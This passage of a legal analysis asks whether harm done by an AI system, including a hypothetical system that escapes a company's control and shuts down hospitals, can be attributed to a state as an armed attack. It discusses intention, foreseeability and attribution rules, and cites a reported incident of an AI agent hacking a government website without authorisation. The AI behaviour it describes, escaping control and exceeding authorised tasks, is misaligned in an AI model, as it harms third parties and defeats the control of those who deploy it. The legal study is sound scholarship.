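Olivier Corten, a leading defender of the requirement, calls intention "an essential characteristic of the use of force under the Charter". In his view, a state uses force against another when it decides to act in a way it knows will defy that state, whatever its deeper motive. Christian Henderson reaches a similar result from the rule against intervention, which forbids a state to coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide for itself. In the Nicaragua case, the Court described force as a particularly obvious form of coercive intervention, and Henderson thinks "unintentional coercion" is a misnomer. Other arguments rely on related rules. Article 2(4) forbids threats and uses of force in the same sentence, and a threat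 has to be intentional, which suggests that a use of force must be too. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928 renounced war "as an instrument of national policy", and pursuing a policy is a deliberate act.

Corten's best evidence is how states have behaved after mistakes. Swiss artillery once fired five shells into Liechtenstein during an exercise, and a pilot from the United Arab Republic (Egypt) mistakenly attacked the Federation of South Arabia. Pobjie reports that the states involved did not invoke Article 2(4) in either case. When governments negotiated the General Assembly's 1974 Definition of Aggression, they unanimously refused to treat an act committed by mistake as aggression. Iraq's delegate gave the hypothetical example of a regiment that knowingly crosses a border without permission in order to sunbathe on a beach, and no state called that a use of force.

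Corten concedes that aggression is a narrower idea than force, so the 1974 negotiations do not settle what Article 2(4) means. The concession matters less for Article 51, because the French text of that Article uses the term *agression armée* and the Court in the Nicaragua case took its description of armed bands from the 1974 Definition. State H could therefore rely on the negotiations more heavily to interpret "armed attack" than Corten can to interpret "force".

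The states' silence is weaker evidence. Liechtenstein had good reason to settle the matter quietly with Switzerland. Tom Ruys, who has studied such incidents at length, finds that states often avoid the language of Articles 2(4) and 51 when an incursion seems to lack hostile intent, but he warns that this restraint does not necessarily reflect their view of the law.

Pobjie supports only part of the requirement. An intention to act is different from an intention to produce a particular effect. Requiring an intention to act excludes accidents, such as a missile that launches itself, but not mistakes, such as a deliberate strike on the wrong building. Pobjie thinks the text of Article 2(4), which requires states to "refrain" from using force "against" others, strongly suggests that at least the act must be intended. The text does not mention intended effects, and Pobjie finds arguments both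 for and against requiring an intention to coerce. Pobjie concludes that hostile or coercive intent is "an indicative element", meaning a factor that helps to show that an act was a use of force but need not be present in every case.

### The case against requiring it

Buchan answers each of the arguments from neighbouring rules. The Charter bans more than the Kellogg–Briand Pact did, so the Pact is a poor guide to it. Intervention involves coercion, while force involves violence, which a state can use without trying to make anyone do anything. The Charter bans threats and uses of force in the same sentence, but they are different acts. The International Law Commission, the United Nations body that drafted the standard rules on state responsibility, left the question of fault to each individual rule.

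Buchan's positive evidence comes from governments' published statements on cyber operations. None of them makes intention or negligence a condition of a breach of Article 2(4). Australia and New Zealand count effects that are "intended or reasonably expected", and the African Union counts "expected" effects. The United States lists intent among several factors to weigh. These statements are recent and were written with runaway code in mind, which makes them more relevant to State V than stray Swiss shells. But they are general policy papers, and a government that leaves out a condition has not necessarily rejected it. Buchan discounts China's failure to mention Article 2(4) after the 1999 bombing of its embassy in Belgrade, so he should not put too much weight on omissions from these papers either.

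Buchan also argues that requiring intent would leave gaps. A state could escape responsibility when its defensive software malfunctions and attacks a foreign network, or when a drone operator jettisons weapons over mountains believed to be empty and hits a village. Victims would have to prove what a government intended. Ian Brownlie, whose 1963 book on the use of force is a classic, thought this close to hopeless and called an intention to commit aggression "something of a chimera" when the suspect is a state. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) argues that AI is also pushing the law away from requiring intent, because opaque, autonomous algorithms make anyone's state of mind hard to establish. It describes the shift towards objective standards as gradual, so the rule is not yet settled.

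These arguments about Article 2(4) do not automatically apply to Article 51. An armed attack is usually understood as a grave use of force, so if Corten and Henderson are right that force must be intended, an armed attack must be intended too. But even if Buchan is right that a state can break Article 2(4) by accident, Article 51 might still require intention as an extra condition. A state that breaks Article 2(4) has to stop and make reparation, whereas a state that commits an armed attack may be bombed in self-defence. Governments might well accept that a state should make reparation for an honest accident but not that it may be bombed for one.

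Katie A. Johnston supplies the missing argument in the same 2026 volume of International Law Studies. Johnston addresses Article 51's threshold directly and argues that the definition of "armed attack" contains no subjective element such as fault or intention. How or why someone decided to use force is irrelevant under the law on resort to force, so it makes no difference whether a human or a machine made the decision, or whether either was mistaken. An adviser to State V should rely on Johnston first and on Buchan for support. But Johnston treats AI as a means of deciding to use force, or of informing the people who decide, and leaves whose force it is to the ordinary rules on attribution. Johnston starts from a use of force and considers whether a mistake stops it from being an armed attack.

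### Causation as the limit

If an attack need not be intended, some other limit must keep states from being responsible for every accident that follows from their conduct. For Buchan, that limit is causation. The state's conduct must be both a factual cause of the harm, meaning the harm would not have happened without it, and a legal cause, meaning the link is close enough for responsibility to be fair.

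Almost any deployment of an AI system will satisfy the factual test, so the outcome depends mostly on the legal test. States describe the legal test differently. Norway looks at whether the harm follows directly, the United States at whether the operation "proximately" results in it, and Australia, New Zealand and the African Union at whether the harm was to be expected. Buchan prefers the expectation test. Directness leaves out the knock-on effects that matter most with software, and he finds proximity too vague to apply consistently. He would ask whether a reasonable state in the same position would have foreseen the harm.

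A state can break Article 2(4) by causing foreseeable harm, even if it did not intend the harm and took care to avoid it. Suppose a state sends a surveillance drone over its neighbour in a forecast storm, meaning only to take photographs, and the drone crashes into a village. The state has broken Article 2(4), but it would not have done so if the forecast had been good and a freak storm had brought the drone down. Buchan imagines a state that plants code in an isolated network at a foreign nuclear plant and does its best to keep the code there. When a technician accidentally lets the code out and it damages other countries, the state is responsible, because clandestine code can be expected to escape. A hacker who tampers with an AI system breaks the chain of causation only if the deploying state could not reasonably have foreseen the tampering.

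The rule is strict for states that release AI they have not tested properly. Buchan argues that almost anything such a system does is foreseeable, because the state knew it could not predict the system's behaviour. He applies this even to software that was sent to copy files but learns to delete data or shut down networks. A state that was not reasonably confident about what its software would do should be held responsible for what the software does.

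Buchan's test is unclear about how likely the harm must be. He defines foreseeability as whether a reasonable state would have foreseen that the harm would occur "in the ordinary course of events", but for AI that acquires the ability to attack, he asks only whether such a state would have foreseen "the potential for force". A 10% chance of disaster would meet the second standard but probably not the first. Critics say foreseeability leads to "infinite liability" because almost anything can be foreseen, and Buchan replies that an objective standard limits liability. That reply is more convincing for drones than for advanced AI, because researchers have publicly predicted nearly every kind of AI catastrophe. Under the looser standard, a state that released a powerful system could hardly call any harm unforeseeable.

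Foreseeability already plays some part in the law of self-defence. Buchan notes in a footnote that the *Tallinn Manual* counts all the reasonably foreseeable effects of a cyber operation when deciding whether it is grave enough to be an armed attack. This rule determines how much harm to count once there is an operation to attribute it to.

### The Belgrade embassy and Iran Air Flight 655

Writers usually test these theories against two American mistakes. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed several Chinese nationals. The embassy had moved in 1996, but the official map did not show the new site, even after revisions in 1997 and 1998. The crew meant to destroy the building at the target coordinates, but nobody showed that the United States meant to attack China.

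Supporters of hostile intent point out that China complained of a violation of its sovereignty and of the Vienna conventions on diplomatic relations, without naming the ban on force. Buchan cites the Security Council debate, where China said that the United States had "attacked" its embassy and had broken international law "[w]hether deliberate or not", and Russia and Iraq said the bombing violated the UN Charter. He concludes that these states probably had Article 2(4) in mind and were applying objective responsibility. His reading of the debate is fair, but the incident does not support so strong a conclusion. As he acknowledges, the same statements also fit a standard of general intent, since the United States certainly meant to use force against someone, or of negligence, since the map was out of date.

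The other mistake happened in the Gulf less than three months after the strikes that followed the mining of the *Samuel B. Roberts*. On 3 July 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner with 290 people on board, after its crew mistook it for an Iranian fighter. The crew relied on reports from the ship's computerised defence system, so this is the closer parallel to an AI error. Iran maintained that the shooting was deliberate. In its written argument to the International Court of Justice, it added that a mistake would have been grossly negligent and would not have made the shooting "any less unlawful". Buchan takes this as support for a negligence standard, although the last remark, read alone, does not require negligence. The two governments settled the case in 1996, before the Court ruled.

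The crew of the *Vincennes* believed they were firing in self-defence. Leys explains that this belief did not make firing lawful, because force in self-defence must be necessary to respond to an armed attack, and it cannot be necessary if no attack has occurred. He concludes that a state whose autonomous weapon fires in mistaken self-defence should expect to be held responsible. State V runs the same risk if it bombs a data centre and is wrong about what was inside.

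The Belgrade and Iran Air incidents weaken the specific-intent rule, because neither China nor Iran accepted that hitting the wrong target excused the attack. The embassy case, at least, also somewhat weakens the hostile-intent rule. The incidents offer almost no guidance on a system that acts on nobody's orders, since in both cases members of a state's armed forces deliberately fired a weapon. Neither incident produced a ruling on whether the victim could have used force in reply. The Court had another chance to address mistaken uses of force in 2002, when Nigeria defended its troops' presence on a disputed peninsula partly as a "reasonable mistake" about the border. The judges decided that the land belonged to Cameroon but did not rule on whether Nigeria had used force unlawfully.

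### The three versions

In version 1 the company intends to build a product, and nobody intends harm. Dropping the intention requirement does not help State V, because causation is traced back from harm, and no harm has happened yet. State V can still improve its later position by sending State H its evidence and its 10% estimate now. That will make it much harder for State H to say afterwards that nobody could have foreseen the disaster.

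The dispute over intention makes the most practical difference in Version 3, where State H's military released the system against State V's networks. Suppose its orders were to disable a military network, but the system also shut down State V's hospitals. Under specific intent, State V could count only the damage to the military network, which might not be grave enough for an armed attack. Under hostile intent, it could also count the hospitals, because State H meant to use force against State V, even though the damage went further than planned. A neighbouring state whose hospitals also failed would have no claim under hostile intent, and State H would quote the Court's words about mines that were not "aimed specifically" at the United States. The neighbour would have a claim under general intent, and also under objective responsibility if the spread was foreseeable.

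The difference is greater if State H's orders were only to copy files. Nobody then meant to use force, so State H is not responsible for an armed attack under any version of the intention requirement, even if thousands of patients die. Objective responsibility would still cover State H if a reasonable state would have expected the system to spread or turn destructive. A state whose military releases self-spreading software without knowing where it will stop would probably be responsible on that basis. State V would still have to prove that State H released the software. Matching serial numbers were not enough to prove the case against Iran, so code resembling State H's earlier code might not be enough either.

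In version 2, State V fails any test of intention unless the system's own aims can count as a hostile intention. Whether they can is part of a separate dispute about whether the system can be an attacker. Under objective responsibility, State V no longer has to show that anyone meant to harm it or to use force. It still has to show that someone used force, and Buchan's theory does not identify anyone who did. His examples all begin with a state that deploys something, such as a drone or spyware, and he says expressly that a lawyer must identify the state's own conduct before asking what that conduct caused. In version 2, a company built the system and lost control of it, and State H did not release anything.

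Foreseeable harm does not turn every dangerous activity into a use of force. An engineer whose badly built dam floods a foreign town has not attacked anyone, even if he foresaw the flood. State V therefore could not show that the company used force by training the system merely because experts had warned of the disaster and it would not have happened without the training. Buchan's closest case to version 2 is file-copying software that learns to destroy data. It counts as a use of force because a government sent it into another country's networks. State V could make the same argument if State H's intelligence service had been running the escaped system abroad. If State V can point only to a company's failed experiment, it has suffered harm that looks like the result of an armed attack, but it cannot yet attribute a use of force to anyone.

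## Deciding whether the host state is the attacker

In version 2, the escaped AI system is shutting down State V's hospitals, and State V cannot yet say who is using force against it. State H is the obvious candidate because a company there built and first ran the system, but a state is not legally responsible for everything its companies and residents do. To treat State H as an attacker, State V's adviser has to find a strong enough link between the harm and State H's government.

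The International Law Commission set out the possible links between conduct and a state in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, which it published with commentaries. The Articles are not a treaty, but the International Court of Justice has treated the most important ones as customary law. Conduct that fits none of the listed links is not the state's, unless a special rule applies. Under the commentary, attribution does not rest on factual causation, so State V cannot hold State H responsible for the system's acts merely because the disaster would not have happened without State H's data centres.

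The commentary illustrates the rule on private conduct with the 1923 killing of Enrico Tellini, an Italian general. Gunmen killed him on Greek territory while he was working for an international commission on the Greek-Albanian border. Within days Italy bombarded and occupied the Greek island of Corfu. Jurists advising the League of Nations later concluded that a state is responsible for such a crime only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to catch the criminals. State V would repeat Italy's reasoning if it bombed State H simply because the harm began there.

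### State bodies and public powers

The adviser should start with Article 4, which makes a state responsible for its organs. These include ministries, armed forces, intelligence services, courts and provincial governments, as well as junior officials. The kind of work does not matter, so an army unit that trains a model to schedule deliveries is acting as the state. State H also could not escape responsibility by registering its cyber command as a company, because a body that in fact acts as a state organ counts as one whatever its legal form.

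The International Law Commission treats a company as separate from the state even if the state founded and owns it, unless the company is a device for fraud or evasion. In one case before the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, a state-owned oil company had seized property, but the seizure was not Iran's act because nobody proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct it. The tribunal did attribute a company's conduct to the state where the state had used its control of the company to achieve a particular result. If State H owns 60% of the AI company, the adviser should look for evidence that the government told the company what to do with the system.

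Article 5 covers companies and other bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as private prison guards or airlines with immigration powers, but only while they use those powers. A railway company with its own police acts for the state when it polices the trains but not when it sells tickets. If State H's law gave the AI company the job of defending government networks, and the company's defensive system attacked State V, State H would probably be responsible. It would not be responsible on this basis for an attack by the company's consumer chatbot.

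State H does not make a training run its own conduct by licensing it, however detailed the safety conditions. Under the commentary, the law must authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority, not merely permit it as part of general regulation. A different rule would also have the perverse effect of giving governments that regulated AI closely more responsibility than those that ignored it.

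Under Article 7, a state remains responsible when its organs, or bodies with public powers, exceed their authority or disobey orders. The leading example is the Caire case, in which two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, took him to a barracks when they failed, and shot him. Mexico was responsible because the officers had acted under cover of their official status and used means which that status gave them. If State H's officers had orders only to copy files but released a destructive system, State H would be responsible. It would not be responsible under Article 7 if one of them stole the system and sold it to criminals for private gain.

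### Instructions, direction or control

Most AI companies are neither state organs nor holders of public power, so the argument will usually depend on Article 8. It attributes a private person's conduct to the state if the person acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In an article on cyber operations by non-state actors, Mačák argues that these are three separate standards, and the Commission agrees that any one of them is sufficient. But the instructions, direction or control must relate to the conduct that caused the harm.

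Suppose State H's defence ministry pays the company to build a system that analyses satellite images, and the system escapes and attacks hospitals. The ministry's instructions covered only image analysis. According to the commentary, a state that gives private contractors lawful instructions does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. A contract to penetrate State V's networks would be much better evidence that State H was the attacker, especially if the damage occurred during that operation.

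If a system went out of control, both states could quote the commentary. State H would point out that a state is not responsible for conduct that was only "incidentally or peripherally associated" with the state's operation and that escaped its direction or control. State V would reply that people under a state's effective control still act for it when they ignore particular instructions. State V has the better argument if the system went too far during an operation that State H was directing against State V, but State H does if the system escaped from a contractor's laboratory during unrelated work.

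The phrase "effective control" comes from the Nicaragua case, where the International Court of Justice considered whether killings and kidnappings by the contras were acts of the United States. The Court was willing to assume that the United States had played a "preponderant or decisive" part in organising the contras, selecting their targets and planning their operations. It still found that this did not amount to effective control of the operations in question, because the contras could have committed the crimes without American control.

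The Court attributed the mining of Nicaragua's ports and the attacks on its oil installations to the United States because American agents had directed and supported those operations. The Central Intelligence Agency had also given the contras a manual that advised them on "neutralizing" judges and officials. The Court held the United States responsible for encouraging violations of the laws of war through the manual, but not for the violations themselves. Likewise, a government that pressed an AI company to skip its safety tests would be responsible for that pressure if it broke an international obligation, but would not automatically be responsible for what the system did.

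State V might prefer the looser test of "overall control". The appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used it in the Tadić case in 1999 to decide whether a conflict was international. Giving a group money and equipment was not enough to meet the test, but a state that also helped to plan and supervise the group's military operations could meet it. In 2007 the International Court of Justice refused to use overall control to decide state responsibility because it stretched the connection between a state and its organs too far. An adviser should therefore assume that State V has to prove effective control.

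*Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation* (Tsvetelina van Benthem, EJIL: Talk!, 2026) lists several real incidents from 2026 in which AI agents hacked outsiders. In one, an OpenAI agent hacked an Australian government website without instructions or authorisation. The harm was nowhere near an armed attack, but the same attribution rules apply to small and large harms. Nothing in van Benthem's account connects the American government to the hack, so on those facts it was not an act of the United States.

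### A government order to continue

State H can also become responsible later under Article 11 if it acknowledges and adopts the private conduct as its own.

The standard example is the seizure of the American embassy in Tehran by militants in November 1979. The International Court of Justice held in 1980 that the initial seizure was not Iran's act, although Iran had breached its duty to protect the embassy. After the seizure, Ayatollah Khomeini approved the occupation and declared that the hostages would stay until the United States handed over the former shah. The Court treated the occupation from that point on as an act of the Iranian state.

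State H would not adopt the system's acts merely by approving of them publicly, for example if a minister remarked that State V deserved its blackout. But if the government ordered the company to keep the system running, and offered to stop it in return for concessions, it would be using the harm as Iran used the hostages. The order could make State H responsible under Article 8 for what followed, and the bargaining could make it responsible under Article 11, perhaps even for the earlier damage.

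### Substantial involvement

State V can also rely on State H's own conduct, without attributing the company's or the system's conduct to State H. The 1974 Definition of Aggression covers sending armed bands to carry out grave attacks on another state, as well as a state's "substantial involvement therein". The International Court of Justice accepted this passage as customary law, but did not read it as covering giving rebels weapons or logistical support.

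In Nicaragua v. United States, the International Court of Justice held that arming rebels is not an armed attack, but it gave little explanation. The definition it relied on suggests a reason. It covers a state's sending of armed bands or its "substantial involvement therein", and "therein" appears to refer to the sending, so a state must help dispatch the fighters, not merely equip them. In its findings on American support for the contras, the Court also treated arming them as a threat or use of force, but not merely funding them. Together, these rulings rank a state's support by seriousness, from funding fighters to arming them to helping send them, and only the last can be an armed attack.

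| Support for an armed group | The Court's classification | Rough AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Money alone | Unlawful intervention, but not force | A subsidy for a company that is attacking State V |
| Weapons and training | Can be a use of force, but not an armed attack | Chips, code and engineers for that company |
| Sending the group to carry out a grave attack | Armed attack | An order to release the system against State V |

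Two of the three dissenting judges thought the Court had set the threshold too high. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, argued that Nicaragua's help to the guerrillas in El Salvador amounted to substantial involvement. Robert Jennings, the British judge, agreed that supplying weapons was not enough by itself, but thought it could be an important part of an armed attack when combined with other involvement. On Jennings's approach, a government that supplied computing power, staff and intelligence for an attack might be an attacker even if it never gave the final order.

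The AI equivalents in the table assume that the company is trying to attack State V. The contras and the Salvadoran guerrillas both meant to fight, but an AI company may only be trying to build a useful product. Subsidizing such a company is weaker evidence that the host state is the attacker than any kind of support the Court considered, and it may be lawful.

### The duty of prevention

State H may still have broken the law. A state has a duty to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not seriously harm other states. In the Corfu Channel case (1949), which concerned mines in Albanian waters, the Court referred to every state's obligation not to knowingly let its territory be used for acts that violate other states' rights.

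The Bosnian Genocide case is the clearest example of the difference between doing harm and failing to prevent it. In July 1995 Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys after capturing Srebrenica. Serbia had supported those forces and paid some of their officers, and Bosnia argued that this made the genocide Serbia's own act. The Court disagreed in 2007. It found that the forces were not Serbian organs, that they did not depend on Serbia completely enough to be treated as organs, and that nobody had shown that Serbia had instructed or effectively controlled the massacre.

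But the International Court of Justice's press release on its judgment, *Application of the Convention* (2007), announced that Serbia had violated its obligation to prevent the genocide. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* explains that this duty requires a state to take all measures reasonably available to it, but not to succeed. Serbia had influence over the Bosnian Serb leaders and reason to know of the danger, but it did nothing. Forlati's *The Legal Obligation to Prevent Genocide* notes that only a manifest breach of this duty makes a state responsible. Serbia owed no compensation because the Court could not conclude with enough certainty that action by Serbia would have stopped the killing.

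That duty came from the Genocide Convention, but the Court described a broader one in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change. It held that customary law requires states to act with due diligence to prevent significant harm to the environment, including the climate. The diligence required depends on the scientific evidence, the state's capabilities, and the probability and severity of the harm. The Court mentioned fossil fuel subsidies and exploration licences as conduct that may be wrongful. A state may also breach the duty by failing to regulate private emitters, but it is then responsible for its own failure, and their emissions do not become acts of the state.

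This changes the significance of an AI company's licences and subsidies. They do little to make the system's acts attributable to State H, but they could help to prove that State H knew about a dangerous project and encouraged it without adequate safeguards. State V would have to extend the opinion beyond the environment. Rohit Gupta's *Who Let the Bots Out* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) proposes a similar extension to rogue autonomous systems. Gupta acknowledges that the usual definition of transboundary harm requires physical consequences, which could exclude some cyber harm, and that a state may argue that it did its best or that nobody could have predicted what the system would do.

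If State H breaches this duty, it must stop the breach and make reparation for the harm its failure caused. State V could also take countermeasures to make State H comply. These are steps that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending a trade agreement. Under the Commission's Articles, countermeasures may not involve the use of force.

Breaching this duty does not make State H an attacker, because the breach consists of inadequate effort rather than force. If two states hosted identical systems that did identical damage, only the one that failed to inspect its laboratories would have broken the duty. If every such failure were an armed attack, State V could also avoid the effective control test by showing only that State H should have stopped someone it did not control.

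### The argument that toleration should count as more

The best argument against this result is that a state may deliberately let the harm continue. Suppose State H knows that the servers are killing patients in State V and can shut them down in ten minutes, but refuses because its own army finds the chaos useful. It seems artificial to put State H's government in the same category as one with too few inspectors.

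This argument has some legal support. The UN General Assembly's 1970 declaration on friendly relations treats "acquiescing" in organised terrorist activity as a breach of the ban on force if the activity involves force. An inter-American resolution that the International Court of Justice quoted in the Nicaragua case listed "tolerating" armed activities alongside organising and financing them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States told the Security Council that they had been possible because the Taliban government let al-Qaeda use Afghanistan as a base. Few governments objected when it then used force against the Taliban as well as al-Qaeda.

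These sources show that tolerating an attacker is unlawful, and perhaps that it can breach Article 2(4), but not that it is an armed attack. A state that arms an attacker does not thereby commit an armed attack, so it would be odd if a state that only tolerated one did. The 1970 declaration also refers to activities "directed towards" violence, which does not describe a laboratory accident. In 2005 the Court declined to treat the Congolese government's inaction against rebels in a remote border area as toleration, so a state's inability to stop an attacker does not even establish acquiescence.

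It is still worth asking a court to treat State H's inaction as an attack when State H knows about the harm, could easily stop it and has no innocent reason to refuse. Once State H protects the servers or orders the company to leave them running, State V can rely on Articles 8 and 11 instead.

### Whether autonomy breaks the link

State H's lawyers might argue that even a system its army released was acting for itself. The legal scholar Jaemin Lee, as described in Gupta's Verfassungsblog essay, suggests that AI systems may eventually become so autonomous that holding their creators or owners responsible would be problematic. By Gupta's account, Bérénice Boutin's *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* attributes a system's conduct to the state when people control it directly, can override it, or use it only to assist their decisions, because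 a commander chose to deploy it. But Boutin does not attribute conduct to the state when a fully autonomous system goes beyond its mandate, since the causal link to the commander becomes too weak.

Gupta replies that causation is the wrong test because the law of state responsibility does not use it to attribute conduct. Paola Gaeta would attribute the conduct of even a fully autonomous system to the state whose personnel deployed it. Albader argues in the Harvard National Security Journal that, under the laws of war, a state is always responsible for its own weapons' malfunctions. Albader also rejects the defence of *force majeure*, which excuses a breach when an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes compliance impossible. A state that deploys such a weapon knows it may malfunction or be hacked, and so has accepted the risk. In 1906 a French warship accidentally killed an American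 during firing practice, and France was still responsible.

Pacholska (2022), in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction*, finds no special problem with existing weapons, because a commander authorises their use. For future weapons that can change their own rules of operation, Pacholska proposes changing the law to treat the machines much like state organs. Combined with Article 7, this change would make a state responsible even when its system disobeyed orders. Gupta points out that the Commission's Articles assume a human being behind every organ or entity, and would rely on the duty of prevention until the law develops.

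The replies are more convincing than the claim that autonomy prevents attribution, at least for a weapon that a state has released. The launch of a faulty missile can be attributed to the army that fired it without deciding whether the missile is a state organ. But most of this literature concerns the laws of war, and almost all of it starts with a state that deploys a system, so neither side gives State V a way to attribute an accident at a private company to the host state.

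### The answer in each version

In version 3, State H is responsible for the release because its military, which released the system, is a state organ. The unintended spread does not change that, although State H may still dispute whether it intended to use force and how much of the damage counts. If criminals had instead stolen the system from a military laboratory, State H would probably be responsible only for poor security.

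In version 1, the company is private and has attacked nobody, so State H is not an attacker. Nationalising the company would make little difference, because a state training run is not an armed attack either. A government decision to use the system against State V would be decisive, because the dispute would then be about an expected attack by a state. Even without such a decision, State H has to take precautions, and State V may have a claim before any harm occurs. In 2015 the Court held that Costa Rica had wrongly failed to assess the environmental effects of a border road, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm.

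In version 2, State H is not the attacker, even if it subsidised the company, licensed the training run and bought some of its products. It may have breached its duty of prevention if it ignored clear warnings. The fact most likely to make State H the attacker is an order to keep the system running, given after State H knew what the system was doing to State V. Without such an order, State H's own failing hospitals are good evidence that it wants the system stopped, and State V has to look for a non-state attacker.

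## Deciding whether a non-state or non-human agent can be the attacker

If State H is not the attacker, State V's adviser has to identify another one, which might be a group of people with no state behind them or the AI system itself. Lawyers have argued for decades about whether such a group can commit an armed attack. No court or government is known to have decided whether an AI system can commit one.

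### Armed groups and the text of Article 51

Article 51 applies if an armed attack occurs "against a Member of the United Nations". The drafters required the victim to be a state but did not say the attacker must be one. In Article 2(4), by contrast, they addressed the ban on force to "All Members". Some lawyers infer that only a state can commit an armed attack, because an armed attack is a grave use of force and the ban on force binds only states. Others reply that the drafters could easily have added "by a state" to Article 51 but did not.

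The International Court of Justice came closest to the restrictive view in its 2004 advisory opinion on Israel's barrier in the occupied West Bank. Israel defended the barrier as self-defence. Its ambassador argued that the Security Council had recognised a right to use force against terrorist attacks, so states must also have a right to take measures short of force. The Court replied in paragraph 139 that Article 51 concerns an "armed attack by one State against another State". Israel had not claimed that a foreign state was behind the attacks, and the Court concluded that Article 51 had "no relevance in this case".

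The Court's second reason was that Israel controlled the territory from which the attacks came, so the threat did not come from abroad, unlike in the cases the Security Council had in mind. The Court would not have needed this reason if only states could commit armed attacks. State V can therefore argue that the opinion does not exclude attacks that a group launches from another country, while State H would quote the sentence about one state attacking another.

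A year later the question came up directly in a case that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had brought against Uganda, whose army moved deep into Congolese territory from August 1998. Uganda said it was defending itself against Ugandan rebels based there, who had carried out five serious attacks in less than two months. According to the headnote to the International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo*, Uganda did not claim that Congo's own army had attacked it. In paragraph 146 the Court found no satisfactory proof that the Congolese government was involved in the rebels' attacks, directly or indirectly. In paragraph 147 it held that Uganda therefore had no right of self-defence against Congo. It saw no need to decide whether international law allows self-defence against "large-scale attacks by irregular forces". The Court also did not reach the questions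 of necessity and proportionality, according to a note from the American Society of International Law.

Two of the judges thought the Court should have answered the question it left open. Kooijmans (2005), in *Separate opinion of Judge Kooijmans*, accepted that for more than fifty years most lawyers had read Article 51 as covering only attacks by states, but he found nothing in its wording that required this. In his view, an operation that would be an armed attack if a regular army carried it out is still one when rebels do. He thought it unreasonable to deny the victim a right of self-defence "merely because there is no attacker State". Simma (2005), in *Separate opinion of Judge Simma*, agreed. He allowed that the restrictive reading might have prevailed for a long time, but wrote that it "ought urgently to be reconsidered".

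Kooijmans considered that the rebel attacks together amounted to an armed attack, and that Uganda could lawfully seize towns and airports near the border in response. But he thought Uganda went far beyond self-defence on 1 September 1998, when it sent a battalion to the airport at Kisangani, a long way from the border. Simma agreed, so Uganda would have lost even on their view. A state that proves a group attacked it still has to keep its response within the usual limits of self-defence.

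Kooijmans added that it did not matter for his purposes whether lawyers called such a response self-defence, necessity or "extra-territorial law enforcement". He would apply the same test under any of these names, and the first question under that test is whether the irregulars' armed action amounts to an armed attack. State V therefore cannot use his remark to avoid the argument about attackers.

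### Government practice since 2001

Simma relied mainly on the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001. The next day, *Security Council Resolution 1368 (2001)* recognised the right of individual or collective self-defence in its preamble and described the attacks as a threat to international peace and security. On 28 September, *UN Resolution 1373 (2001)* reaffirmed the right. Neither resolution named a state as the attacker. Simma thought they could only mean that large-scale attacks by non-state actors can be armed attacks.

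Other lawyers read the Security Council's resolutions on the September 11 attacks more cautiously. The Council wrote of "terrorist attacks", not of an armed attack, and it mentioned the right of self-defence without saying that anyone had triggered it. This reading fits the wording, but it does not easily explain why the Council would mention self-defence the day after the attacks if its members thought the right did not apply.

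Many governments have since acted on the broader view. The coalition that bombed the Islamic State group in Syria said it was acting against the group, not against Syria. Iran has given similar explanations for attacking Kurdish groups in Iraq and, in 2018, an armed group in Syria that it blamed for terrorism. A 2005 African Union treaty includes armed force by non-state actors in its definition of aggression. India has said that the right of self-defence does not depend on whether an attack comes from a state. According to the legal journal JUSTICE, the Institut de Droit International, an association of leading international lawyers, resolved in 2007 that Article 51 "applies as a matter of principle" to armed attacks by non-state actors.

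Syria, Lebanon and other states have protested when foreign forces bombed groups on their territory, mostly on the ground that the strikes violated their sovereignty. These protests do not settle whether a non-state group can commit an armed attack, because a government can accept that the group committed one and still deny that the victim could respond on its territory. Whether the host state was unwilling or unable to stop the group also affects where the victim may use force rather than who attacked it. The American strikes on alleged drug boats have not settled the question either, because the main legal objection was that smuggling drugs is not an armed attack, whoever does it.

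### The law in 2026

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October 2023 revived the debate. Kreß (2026), a professor of international law at Cologne, still finds "genuine legal uncertainty" about whether the right of self-defence applies when a non-state organisation attacks from the territory of a state that has proved unable to prevent it. The editors' *Introduction* (2026) to the same issue of the Israel Law Review summarises a much more confident article by Nicholas Tsagourias, who argues that an armed attack is a factual occurrence and that a state may defend itself whoever committed it.

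The Lieber Institute's *Israel's Right to Self-Defence against Hamas* (2023) gives a practical reason for separating the right of self-defence from the ban on force. States have been reluctant to accept that the ban binds armed groups, because that would treat the groups as their counterparts. If only someone bound by the ban could commit an armed attack, groups and the states that sponsor them could attack with impunity. The Court's method gives this view some support, because in both *Nicaragua* and *Armed Activities* it examined the self-defence claim before it asked whether the defending state had broken the ban.

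An organised group can probably commit an armed attack. Most of the practice since 2001 supports this view, and Article 51's wording allows it. But the International Court of Justice has never accepted it, and State V could lose on the point. Kreß describes uncertainty even about Hamas, which has commanders, fighters and openly hostile aims. A claim that an AI system is the attacker has much less support.

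### People who use the system

Before considering whether the AI system itself is the attacker, the adviser should check whether anyone is using it. Suppose criminals steal the system from the company in State H and release it against State V's hospitals to extort a ransom. The criminals are the possible attackers, and the system is their weapon. Gill and Tibori-Szabó's rule for cyber operations that cause no immediate physical harm would still require an organised armed group. A lone hacker with a powerful enough system could do as much damage as an army without meeting that requirement. Kooijmans's comparison with a regular army might cover the hacker, but he was thinking of armed bands.

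The company is also a non-state actor. In version 2, it has lost control of the system and has not attacked anyone. Its position would be very different if it regained control, saw what the system was doing to State V's hospitals, and kept it running to get money or concessions.

### Harm that nobody ordered

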